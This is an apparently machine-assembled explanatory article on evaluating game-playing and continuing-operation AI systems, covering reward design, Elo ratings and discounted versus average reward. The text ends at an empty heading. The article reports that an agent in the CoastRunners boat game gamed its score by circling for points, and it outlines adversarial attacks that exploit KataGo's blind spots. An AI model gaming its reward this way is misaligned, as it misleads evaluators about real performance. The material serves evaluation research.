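# Evaluating single-task AI systems: bounded games and real-world operations that never end

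## What a game supplies that a continuing operation lacks

A single-task AI system does one job, such as playing Go, sorting parcels or driving passengers. Researchers have long used games to evaluate these systems, because a game ends, has a winner and can start again from the same position. Companies now also run single-task systems in warehouses, cooling plants and taxi services. This work is a continuing operation, in which nothing in the task itself marks when it is over.

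In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid until both pass. They then count their points, and the player with more wins. Anyone can judge how a Go program did by looking at the result, and anyone who doubts it can recount. One win is weak evidence of strength, but a few hundred games give a usable win rate. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play from the results of games alone.

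Humanoid robots at Robot Era, a company in Beijing, sort more than 1,000 parcels an hour, according to Liu and Fu (2026) in *Humanoid robots sort over 1,000 parcels per hour*. That rate doesn't show how many parcels went down the wrong chute, how often a worker had to clear a jam, or how a human crew would have done on the same belt. A longer run helps somewhat. Figure AI, an American company, had a robot work around the clock in a test that Kowal described in *Amerykanie pokazali coś, co mnie niepokoi* (2026), but somebody still had to decide what to count and when to stop counting.

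### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. Its vocabulary is useful even for systems that do not learn. In the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) describes a loop between an agent (the system) and its environment (everything outside it). The agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment responds with a new observation and usually a reward, which is a single number. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time.

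For the Go program, the observation is the board and the action is a move. The reward can be zero until the last move, then plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. For the parcel robot, the observation might be a camera image and the positions of its joints, and the action a set of motor commands. Its designers have to choose the reward themselves and justify their choice. They might choose plus one for every parcel in the right chute.

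The policy is the rule by which the system chooses its next action from what it observes. The return is the total reward from a given moment on, often with later rewards discounted, meaning they count for less. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, after which nothing carries over. A terminal state, such as checkmate, ends the episode by the task's own rules. Murphy defines it as a state that leads only back to itself and gives zero reward, so the agent's total can't change once it gets there. A reset then returns the system and its surroundings to a starting state, which in Go is an empty board.

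A continuing task has no terminal state. Hugging Face's online course lesson *Type of tasks* contrasts a level of Super Mario Bros. with an automated stock trader. The level ends when the player dies or reaches the finish, while the trader runs until its owners stop it. For continuing tasks, Murphy replaces the sum of rewards with an average.

The terms for these tasks are easy to confuse. Murphy calls the tasks "continual", whereas Naik, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Continuing Setting*, distinguish "continuing" from both "continual" and "continuous". A continuing task has no end. Continual learning, as Molina uses the term in *What is an intelligent system?* (2020), is a system's ability to keep improving throughout its working life. An ordinary thermostat performs a continuing task but learns nothing. "Continuous" describes quantities that vary smoothly.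 Payne's course slides, *Intelligent Agents* (2013), give taxi driving as an example of a continuous environment and chess as an example of a discrete one.

The reward that trains a system can differ from the measure that an evaluator applies to it. Molina treats the performance measure as an external criterion that designers choose when they specify the system. As Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu note in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), developers often train programs on Atari video games with every reward reduced to minus one, zero or plus one, and then report the original game score. In Go, a win can serve as both the reward and the measure. The two can easily differ in a warehouse, since a reward of one point per parcel doesn't depend on how gently the robot handles the parcels.

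### What comes free with the game

The evaluator of a Go program gets six things without having to arrange them. The table lists each one with its nearest substitute in three real operations.

| The game supplies | Parcel robot | Cooling plant | Taxi fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| An end | A shift change, or a cut-off that someone picks | The end of a season or a contract | Each trip ends; the service goes on |
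| An agreed verdict | Counts of sorted, missed and damaged parcels, with no agreed weights | Energy use and time within temperature limits, which pull against each other | Completed trips, waiting times, crashes, complaints |
| An identical restart | Workers can clear the belt, but different parcels arrive next | Weather and heat load do not repeat | Cars and riders carry on from wherever they are |
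| Fixed rules | New packaging and labels | Aging pumps, new equipment, new tariffs | Roadworks, new laws, other drivers' habits |
| Cheap repetition | An hour of sorting takes an hour and wears the gripper | One summer a year | Every mile costs money and carries some risk |
| An opponent | A human crew or an older machine on similar parcels | The previous controller, in last year's weather | Human drivers on comparable roads |

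The restart is probably the least visible of the six, but it matters a great deal. Payne calls an environment episodic when an agent's performance in one episode has no link to its performance in another. If a program does not change between games, a hundred games from an empty board are close to a hundred independent measurements of the same thing. In a sorting operation, a jam in hour 40 spoils hour 41, and a worn gripper spoils every hour after it, so a hundred consecutive hours give the evaluator less evidence than the count suggests. Designers cannot always fix this by resetting more often. Wan and colleagues cite inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as cases in which the designer does not control the surroundings and so cannot reset them.

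Without a restart, two systems rarely face the same conditions, so raw counts are misleading. Tileworld, a simulated grid that Payne uses as an example, has a partial remedy. Holes appear and disappear at random, and an agent pushes tiles into them. Its score for a run is the number of holes it filled divided by the number that appeared. The same calculation works for parcels. Suppose one robot sorts 900 of the 1,000 parcels that reach it and another sorts 1,000 of 1,250. The second has the higher count, but it sorted only 80 percent of its parcels, while the first sorted 90 percent. The calculation corrects for how much work arrived but not for how hard it was, so the comparison is still unfair if the second robot had heavier parcels.

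An opponent also provides a standard for sufficient performance. Molina gives the example of chess, where a player who wins more games than another is generally considered better. Nobody has to set a passing mark. For other systems, Molina notes that the best possible performance is often out of reach, and in practice the goal is to exceed a sufficient threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and could base it on how human workers perform, how the old machine performed, or what customers will tolerate. These can give different thresholds for the same robot.

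Repetition is the only item on the list that engineers can partly restore, by using a simulation. A simulated warehouse runs faster than a real one and can be restarted at any time. But the results describe the simulated warehouse, so somebody has to show that the real one behaves the same way.

### Goals to reach and goals to keep

Much of the trouble with ends and verdicts comes from the kind of goal involved. Researchers who design software agents distinguish an achievement goal, which is to bring something about once, from a maintenance goal, which is to keep something true. Molina's example of an achievement goal is a self-driving car's destination, which the system discards on arrival. Molina's example of a maintenance goal is a thermostat's temperature range, which stays in force after the room first reaches it. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*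 says that an achievement goal must hold in the final state, and a maintenance goal in every state along the way. *Exercise 11.1* from AIMA-exercises, an open collection of textbook problems, uses the example of suspending a chandelier above the ground. Throwing the chandelier into the air does not count, because it stays above the ground only for a moment.

"Keep the building at 21 degrees" is a maintenance goal, so the controller never finishes it. If the thermometer still reads 21 after a year, the most one can say is that the controller has worked so far. Payne specifies a maintenance task by a set of bad states that the agent must avoid. Entering any of them means the agent has failed, but it never conclusively succeeds, however long it avoids them. An achievement task is the reverse: the agent succeeds once it reaches a good state, but without a deadline it never conclusively fails.

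Taken strictly, Payne's standard would fail almost any heating system, because sooner or later someone props a door open in January. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) use a more forgiving standard in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*. Their agent monitors the condition and, if it fails, adopts a recovery goal to restore it. If the agent can foresee a failure, it may adopt a preventive goal first. Both are achievement goals with a clear end, after which the agent goes back to monitoring. The maintenance goal itself has a "success condition", but the name is misleading. Harland et al. make clear that when this condition comes true, the goal has only stopped being relevant, as might happen when the building's tenants move out.

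The same three researchers had earlier tried to measure progress toward such a goal. In *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (2015), Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith wrote that a maintenance goal is never "complete" in the way an achievement goal can be. They instead proposed two percentages, one for how close the goal is to becoming irrelevant and one for how far the agent has got in repairing a violation. Their example is a Mars rover that must keep its battery at 30 percent or more while it explores a rock and a canyon. Once it has explored the rock, the first percentage is 50. When the rover then finds four targets in the canyon, the figure drops to 20 because only one item out of five is done, even though nothing has gone wrong with the battery. The percentage tracks how much of the mission is left, which is useful for planning, but an evaluator who wants to know how well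 the rover kept its battery charged needs to measure how often, how far and for how long the charge fell below 30 percent.

The building needs similar numbers, which depend on choices made beforehand. No room stays at exactly 21 degrees, so someone sets a tolerance, say from 20.5 to 21.5. With one reading a minute, a 30-day month yields 43,200 readings. If 99 percent of them fall within the range, the temperature is outside it for 432 minutes, a little over seven hours. No one would notice those minutes if they were scattered one at a time through the month, but in a single winter night they would mean a cold building and angry tenants. Payne lists several ways to value a run: by its worst state, its best state, the sum over all states or their average. The share of time within range is the same for both months, but the worst reading would probably differ.

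Molina distinguishes goals that are conditions to satisfy from preferences to optimize, such as a shorter route. Preferences rank the alternatives but do not indicate when a goal has been met. The operator of a cooling plant usually has both a condition to satisfy, keeping temperatures within limits, and a preference to optimize, using less electricity. Reducing electricity use has no end point either, unless someone sets a target.

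### Endless games and finished trips

Some games end only in defeat. In the endless version of Tetris, the pieces keep falling until the player loses, so the player has a maintenance goal. Horswill's *Describing objectives* gives "stay alive" as its example of such a goal. When a Go program takes on all comers on a public server year after year, each game ends but the service continues, so its operator has to worry about slow replies and crashes as well as wins.

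A designer can also move the boundary without changing the game's screen or controls. Wan and colleagues turned six Atari games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, into continuing tasks. They removed the time limit, treated the restart after the last life as an ordinary event within the task, and deducted one point for each lost life. They did much the same with simulated walking robots, deducting ten points per fall. Systems trained on these continuing versions did better on them than systems trained on the episodic versions, by behaving in ways that led to more frequent restarts but higher rewards. The result shows that where a designer ends a task can change the behavior a system learns. It doesn't show that either formulation is better, because the test favored the systems that had trained on it.

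Real-world work also contains many small tasks that end in success or failure, such as sending a parcel to the right chute. Payne's example of an episodic environment is an assembly line where an agent spots defective parts, and its decision about one part doesn't affect the next. A machine that only reads parcel labels is close to episodic, but a robot arm that pulls parcels from a heap is not, because each parcel it removes shifts the others.

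A taxi trip has a clear start and end, like an episode, but the next trip begins where the last one stopped, with less charge in the battery. Even if a fleet of 100 driverless cars completes every trip it accepts, by evening most of the cars may be standing at the airport with low batteries while people in the city center wait 40 minutes or give up. Trip records don't include the people who give up, so the company has to count requests as well as trips, over a period much longer than a single ride.

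## How a win or a loss trains and ranks a game-playing system

Developers can use the result of a finished game to train a program and, over many games, to rank it against others. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is a clear example because its developers gave it the rules of Go and almost nothing else. Earlier versions had started by training on thousands of games between people (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

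### Training on the final result

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the neural network in AlphaGo Zero. Given a board position and the recent moves, the network produces a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and +1, which is its prediction of the result for the player whose turn it is. The network starts with random settings, so at first both outputs are useless.

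The program then plays against itself. Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, using the network's outputs to choose which moves to explore. The search takes about 0.4 seconds and usually selects much stronger moves than the network would alone. The game ends when both sides pass, when one side resigns a hopeless position, or after 722 moves. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

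The program next attaches this result to every position in the game. If Black wins after 200 moves, the 100 positions with Black to move are labeled +1 and the 100 with White to move are labeled −1. Even the positions where Black blundered get +1, so the labels are unreliable for single moves but useful on average. Suppose 1,000 games pass through nearly the same position and the player to move wins 600 of them. Training reduces the total squared difference between the prediction and the results, which is smallest when the prediction equals their average, (600 − 400) / 1,000 = 0.2. A blunder lowers that average even if some players who make it still win. Exact positions rarely repeat after the opening, so the network has to generalize from similar ones.

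The full quantity that training minimizes is

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result and v is the predicted value. The middle term moves the network's move probabilities, p, toward those from the search, π, so the network learns from more than the final result. The search computes this target at every move from the rules and the network's current predictions. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large.

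After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and takes its place if it wins more than 55 percent of them. Whichever network is kept generates the next 25,000 games. This keeps the opponents close in strength so that the results stay informative, whereas a beginner who plays only champions loses every game and can't tell from the results which moves were good.

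In its first three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games, or about 19 a second. A win or a loss carries at most one bit of information, so the results of all those games would fit in about 0.6 megabytes. This was enough because the rules were exact, the search could derive a lot from them, and each additional game took only computing time. At an hour per trial, a parcel robot would take about 560 years to complete 4.9 million trials.

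After those three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, until then the strongest program. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network, 54 percent against 49 percent on one set of games, but the self-taught program played much better. If the developers had scored their programs on agreement with experts, they would have picked the weaker one. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 collection of anecdotes about reinforcement learning, similarly attributes the discovery of strategies without human precedent to rewarding whatever gets high returns.

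Later in 2017, DeepMind applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and again to Go, under the name AlphaZero. Chess and shogi allow draws, so Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, scored a draw as 0 and had the network predict the expected outcome. They also dropped the 400-game test and kept updating one network.

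### Intermediate rewards in a longer game

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes each defend a base, and the match ends when one side's main building falls. Berner, Brockman and colleagues built OpenAI Five to play it and described the system in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). OpenAI Five takes about 20,000 steps in a 45-minute match, while a game of Go lasts about 150 moves. Working out which steps mattered from a single final result, which researchers call the credit assignment problem, is much harder with 20,000 steps than with 150. OpenAI Five also had no tree search to supply a training target at each step.

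Its designers therefore added rewards for things that experienced players consider good. A win was worth 5 points, a hero's death subtracted 1, and the team earned points for gold, health and destroyed buildings. The designers drew up the list at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later. Some entries offset others. For example, killing an enemy hero subtracted 0.6 points because the gold and experience from a kill already earned so many.

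Destroying an enemy barracks was worth 6 points, and winning was worth 5. But the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and late events would otherwise dominate. After half an hour, a barracks was worth 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3 points, much less than a win.

Berner and colleagues then ran a small experiment to test whether the system needed these extra rewards. A version trained only on wins and losses learned much more slowly, but eventually beat a hand-written program consistently. The result at the end of each game was therefore enough to learn competent play, although the experiment doesn't show whether it would have been enough to beat champions. The full system, trained with the extra rewards, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019.

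### Shaping a reward without changing the best policy

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. The system can learn to collect these extra rewards instead of doing the task. Suppose a Go program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and an extra 0.05 for every stone it captures. A win with 10 captures earns 1.5, while a loss with 60 captures earns 2, so training can favor losing with many captures over winning with few.

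Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, to express how promising it is. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ set to 1, the extra reward is just the change in potential. Over a whole game, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the total is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the designer sets the potential of every terminal state to zero, the total is −Φ(start), whatever the system did in between. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best one is still the best. With γ below 1, the terms cancel in the same way.

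For the Go program, the potential could be 0.05 times its lead in captured stones. Capturing ten stones then earns 0.5, losing ten costs 0.5, and the program gives back whatever remains when the game ends. Repeated exchanges of ten stones for ten earn nothing, but the program still gets an early sign that a capture is usually good. Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary: any addition of another form can change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is harmless too.)

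Berner and colleagues modeled their Dota rewards loosely on this idea, but they note that the guarantee does not apply. One reason is that OpenAI Five kept its reward for gaining gold even after it spent or lost the gold, whereas a potential based on gold in hand would have subtracted that reward.

The theorem guarantees only that the additions leave the best policy unchanged. Training may never find that policy, so two sets of additions covered by the theorem can still lead to different systems after a month of training. The additions also cannot fix a bad original reward, because they preserve whatever policy was best under that reward.

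### Points instead of the race in CoastRunners

The best-known case of a bad original reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players generally try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that OpenAI had trained on these points. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, it scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players.

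Circling was the best way to collect points, so careful shaping would not have helped. The designers needed to change the underlying reward, for instance to finishing position. They could then have added a potential that rose with distance along the course, so the boat gained reward by going forward and lost the same amount by going back.

CoastRunners has a finish line and, like Go, a winner. The designers trained the agent on the score instead of on winning, because the score was easy to read and usually rose when a person raced well. After enough training, a high score no longer meant that the agent was racing well. An evaluator who looked only at the points would have concluded that the boat was better than people at the game. Using the same number for training and testing is a serious problem for evaluation because neither will reveal the error.

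### Win rates and Elo ratings

Ranking starts from the win rate, the share of games that one program wins against another. If two programs have never met, their developers need some way to compare results against different opponents. The Elo system, originally from chess, does this by giving each player a rating R, and predicts the outcome from the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

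The Elo formula predicts that a player will win 50 percent of games against an opponent with an equal rating, and about 76 percent against one rated 200 points lower. In a tournament among Go programs, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858. With that 327-point lead, AlphaGo Zero should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)), or about 87 percent, of their games. It won 89 of the 100 games in their match. The agreement is encouraging, particularly since the programs had five seconds a move in the tournament and two hours each in the match.

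This formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would change no prediction, and researchers have to choose a reference point for the scale. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues included the matches against Lee Sedol and the European champion Fan Hui because ratings based on self-play alone were unrealistically high. Berner and colleagues used a different rating system, TrueSkill, and set random play at zero. Their version that beat the champions scored 254 on that scale, which cannot be compared with an Elo rating of 5,185.

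The certainty of a rating depends on how many games it is based on. If a program's true win rate is p, the typical error in its measured win rate after n independent games is √(p(1 − p)/n). For two evenly matched programs, the margins at the usual 95 percent level are roughly as follows.

| Games played | Margin on the win rate | Margin in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 percentage points | ±70 |
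| 400 | ±5 | ±35 |
| 1,600 | ±2.5 | ±17 |
| 10,000 | ±1 | ±7 |

Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many games. The table also shows the reason for AlphaGo Zero's 55 percent rule, since a new network that is no better than the old one has only about a 2 percent chance of winning more than 220 games out of 400. The match of 89 games to 11 puts the true win rate at roughly 81 to 94 percent, or a gap of 260 to 470 Elo points. A score of 100–0 suggests a true win rate of at least 97 percent but puts no upper limit on the Elo gap.

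These calculations need games that differ from one another. Two programs that always choose the same move in the same position would play the same game every time. Besides their main chess match, Silver, Hubert and colleagues ran 100 games from each of 12 popular human openings, which partly guards against this repetition.

Draws also make Elo leads hard to compare between games. AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish in 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Counting each draw as half a win gives 64 percent, a lead of only about 100 Elo points. In shogi, it beat the program Elmo in 90 games, drew two and lost eight, which gives a lead of about 400. The difference between the two leads may be due more to how often each game ends in a draw than to how much better AlphaZero was than its opponents.

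### What a game score covers

AlphaZero learned three games but needed a separately trained network for each. A network trained for chess cannot play Go well (*Learning to Play*, 2026). In the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) treat strong play in one game and transfer to another as achievements that need separate evidence. They also find that testing is most standardized for bounded games, and much less so for persistent worlds or software that developers keep revising.

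Even within one game, a win rate depends on choices about the conditions of play and how to count unfinished games. OpenAI Five played with 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. When OpenAI opened it to the public for four days, it won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 percent. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team had abandoned the game, often because it was losing but probably sometimes for technical or personal reasons. Excluding all of these games lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0 percent.

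Newer tests make more of these choices explicit. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose AI models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games. Each task has a set starting state, a target and a step limit, and the test reads success directly from the game's internal data. It records progress separately, so a model that completes most of a task gets partial credit but not a success. The game pauses while the model works out its next action, so a high score is little evidence that the model is fast enough to play in real time. A second version without the pause measures that.

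### A blind spot behind a high average

A win rate is an average over the opponents a program happened to meet, so it can miss weaknesses that other opponents would exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this by training a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

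Their first attacker exploited the scoring by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. Those rules gave KataGo no points for an area that still contained a few of the attacker's stones. The researchers then forbade early passes and trained another attacker, which got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and captured the whole group. This attacker won more than 97 percent of games when KataGo played at a strength well above the best humans, and 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

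The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. Human experts learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also worked against other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

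The attack would hardly have affected KataGo's results in ordinary testing. If one opponent in a thousand used it and always won, KataGo's overall win rate would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Its high rating fairly summarized its play against normal opponents but gave no information about how badly it could do against someone looking for a weakness.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The new versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained the attackers further in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One beat the late-2023 version in 65 percent of games, and another beat the May 2024 version in 56 percent, even when KataGo used a large amount of search. A third found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason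 and then couldn't legally take one back.

The researchers also put a Go program through nine rounds of attack and defense. By the end, it lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent as much computing power as the defender, won 81 percent of games against it at a moderate search setting. Using a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

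Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that practices against a copy of itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither learns to exploit it or defend against it. That explanation is plausible but unproven. There is firmer support for testing programs against newly trained opponents, because the defended programs looked safe until somebody trained a new opponent against them. OpenAI ran a similar search with human players when it opened its Dota 2 program to the public for four days. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 won a total of 42 games. That result is reassuring about human opponents but doesn't rule out a weakness that a purpose-trained program could find.

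## How to score a task that never ends

The rewards in a game of Go add up to a finite number, so a developer can compare two programs by their totals. In a task that never ends, the totals can be infinite. Suppose a parcel robot earns one point for every parcel it puts in the right chute. A robot that sorts 1,000 parcels an hour forever and one that sorts 500 an hour forever both earn infinite totals, so a developer can't use the totals to tell which is better.

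Since about 1960, researchers have had two standard ways to score a task that never ends, the average reward per step and the discounted total reward. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) trace the average to Ronald Howard and the discounted total to David Blackwell, though Richard Bellman had studied discounting earlier.

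### Two finite scores

The discounted return gives each reward less weight the later it arrives:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A steady reward of 1 per step gives a return of 1 / (1 − γ), so the return stays finite however long the task runs.

The average reward gives every step the same weight:

r̄ = limit of (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T) / T as T grows without end

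When chance affects the rewards, both formulas use expected values.

The two scores can rank policies differently. Suppose policy A earns 1 per step. Policy B earns nothing for ten steps, perhaps because the robot is recalibrating its gripper, and then earns 2 per step. The discounted return is 1 / (1 − γ) for A and 2γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ) for B.

| Score | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
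| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 7.0 | A |
| Discounted, γ = 0.933 | 14.9 | 14.9 | About equal |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 181 | B |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,980 | B |
| Average reward | 1 | 2 | B |

Multiplying a discounted return by (1 − γ) puts it on the same scale as the average reward. For policy B, whose average reward is 2, the scaled return is 0.70 at γ = 0.9 and 1.98 at γ = 0.999. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) gives the general result that the two scores agree in the limit as γ approaches 1.

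A short test, like a low discount factor, can rank the wrong system higher. After 15 steps, A has earned 15 points and B only 10, but B catches up at step 20 and is ahead from then on.

### The discount factor in seconds

Even with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a score can cover very little time if the system makes decisions often. A discounted score covers roughly the next 1 / (1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, that is ten seconds. A reward ten seconds away keeps about 37 percent of its weight, and a reward a minute away keeps about 0.2 percent. A 30-day month contains about 26 million steps, and the rewards in nearly all of them have no practical effect on a score calculated at the start of the month.

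*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats the discount factor, γ, as part of the objective and separate from the time between decisions. Engineers who change the timing therefore need to adjust γ too. If they upgrade the robot from 10 to 100 decisions a second and leave γ at 0.99, its effective horizon shrinks from ten seconds to one. Keeping the horizon at ten seconds would take a γ of about 0.999.

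The discount sometimes has a meaning outside the algorithm. Dewanto and Gallagher mention interest rates and the risk that an outside event shuts the system down. If the chance of a shutdown is 1 − γ at every step, the expected total reward before the shutdown equals the discounted return. But with γ = 0.99, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would then last ten seconds on average. Interest rates don't justify 0.99 either, since a rate of 5 percent a year corresponds to a horizon of about 20 years. For most continuing operations, a discount factor like 0.99 helps with training but has little to do with what the operator wants.

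### Whether discounting can define a best policy

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make a more basic objection in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. They argue that discounting fails to define a best policy in most realistic continuing tasks, such as managing a warehouse's inventory or controlling the temperature of a data center.

Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted return from every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. Such a policy always exists if the system can store a separate choice for every state. Real tasks have far too many states for this, so developers use function approximation, meaning a neural network or another compact formula that handles similar states in similar ways. A compact formula can represent only some policies, and these may not include one that is best from every state. Among the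 policies it can represent, one may do better from some states and another from others.

In an invented example, parcels arrive in random order, 70 percent of them boxes and 30 percent bags, and a simple controller has to use the same grip for both. The discount factor is 0.8.

| | Firm grip | Gentle grip |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each box | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Reward for each bag | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Discounted return when a box is next | 4.28 | 3.74 |
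| Discounted return when a bag is next | 3.68 | 3.94 |
| Average reward | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The firm grip is better when a box comes next and the gentle grip is better when a bag does, so neither is optimal under the usual definition. (A controller that could change its grip would outperform both.) Average reward gives each policy a single score, and the firm grip's is higher.

One could also get a single number from discounting by averaging the returns over all states, but somebody would have to choose the weights. Naik and colleagues reject weighting by the starting states, because a system that runs for years may never return to them. It seems more sensible to weight each state by how often the policy visits it. For the firm grip, this gives 0.7 × 4.28 + 0.3 × 3.68 = 4.1, which is exactly 0.82 / (1 − 0.8). The same relation holds in general. If the system starts in a state typical of its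 long-run operation, its expected reward at every later step is r̄, and the discounted return is

r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r̄ / (1 − γ)

The discount factor multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so it no longer affects the ranking, which is the same as ranking by average reward.

Training with a discount factor doesn't necessarily maximize average reward, because common algorithms such as Q-learning choose the action with the highest discounted return in each state. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a system that repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 right away and a reward of 2 after five steps. With a low discount factor, these algorithms choose the smaller reward every time.

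The argument about definitions looks sound, and other researchers have acted on it. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the pricing algorithms maximize average reward for this reason. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses the same argument to support average-reward methods for goals written in formal logic. It is less clear how much the problem matters in practice. In the parcel example, the disagreement disappears once γ exceeds about 0.89, because the many later parcels together then outweigh the next one.

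### Raising the discount factor toward one

An obvious reply to Naik and colleagues is therefore to use a higher discount factor. This works in principle, because Blackwell showed in 1962 that any task with a finite number of states and actions has at least one policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Researchers call such a policy Blackwell-optimal, and it also has the highest possible average reward. In the two-policy example, B is Blackwell-optimal because it scores higher than the other policy at every γ above 0.933.

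The threshold depends on how long rewards take to arrive. If B yielded no reward for an hour instead of ten steps, and the system made ten decisions a second, γ would have to exceed 0.99998. Developers rarely know these delays in advance, and Naik and colleagues point out that most algorithms for learning discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives a formula for a γ that is always high enough, based on the number of states and the size and precision of the rewards and probabilities. In theory, researchers can use it to find a policy with the highest average reward by ordinary discounted methods, whatever the structure of the task. But even for a task with just two states, rewards between −1 and 1, and every reward and probability a multiple of a tenth, the formula gives a γ that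 differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻²³. Ordinary computer arithmetic would round this γ to exactly 1.

This is a worst-case figure, and the real threshold can be much lower. Dewanto and Gallagher estimated the threshold at about 0.83 for a simulated task of crossing a 25-by-25 grid, where higher discount factors slowed learning and lower ones led to worse policies.

Trying a few values of γ won't reliably find the threshold. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action is best when γ is below 0.25, worse than another between 0.25 and 0.5, and best again above 0.5, except at 0.75, where it ties with a third. They prove that the better of two policies can switch any number of times as γ rises. A developer who gets the same policy at 0.9 and 0.99 can be somewhat reassured, but could still get a different one at 0.999.

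Discounting remains popular mainly because it makes computation easier. Many algorithms start with rough estimates of how good each state is and improve them in repeated passes. With discounting, each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less. At γ = 0.9, 44 passes are enough to cut that error to 1% of its original size, while at γ = 0.999 it can take about 4,600.

Average-reward methods lack this guarantee, and the simplest version may never converge. A standard remedy is to subtract the estimate for one fixed state after every pass, as described in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues, 2020). Discounting can also make estimates less noisy, and it works without any assumption about which states the system can reach from which others. Many analyses of average reward still build on discounted techniques, according to *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward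 Q-Learning* (2026), and *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) makes clear that the theory of average reward is less developed.

Dewanto and Gallagher nevertheless favor maximizing average reward directly, at least in tasks where the system keeps returning to every state. They also observe that developers who train with a discount factor usually report undiscounted totals from fixed-length test runs, which are closer to an average reward. Training with discounting and reporting results without it seems reasonable. Developers can use whatever discount factor produces the best system, as long as the evaluator scores that system by what the operator cares about and over a long enough run.

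### Values relative to the average

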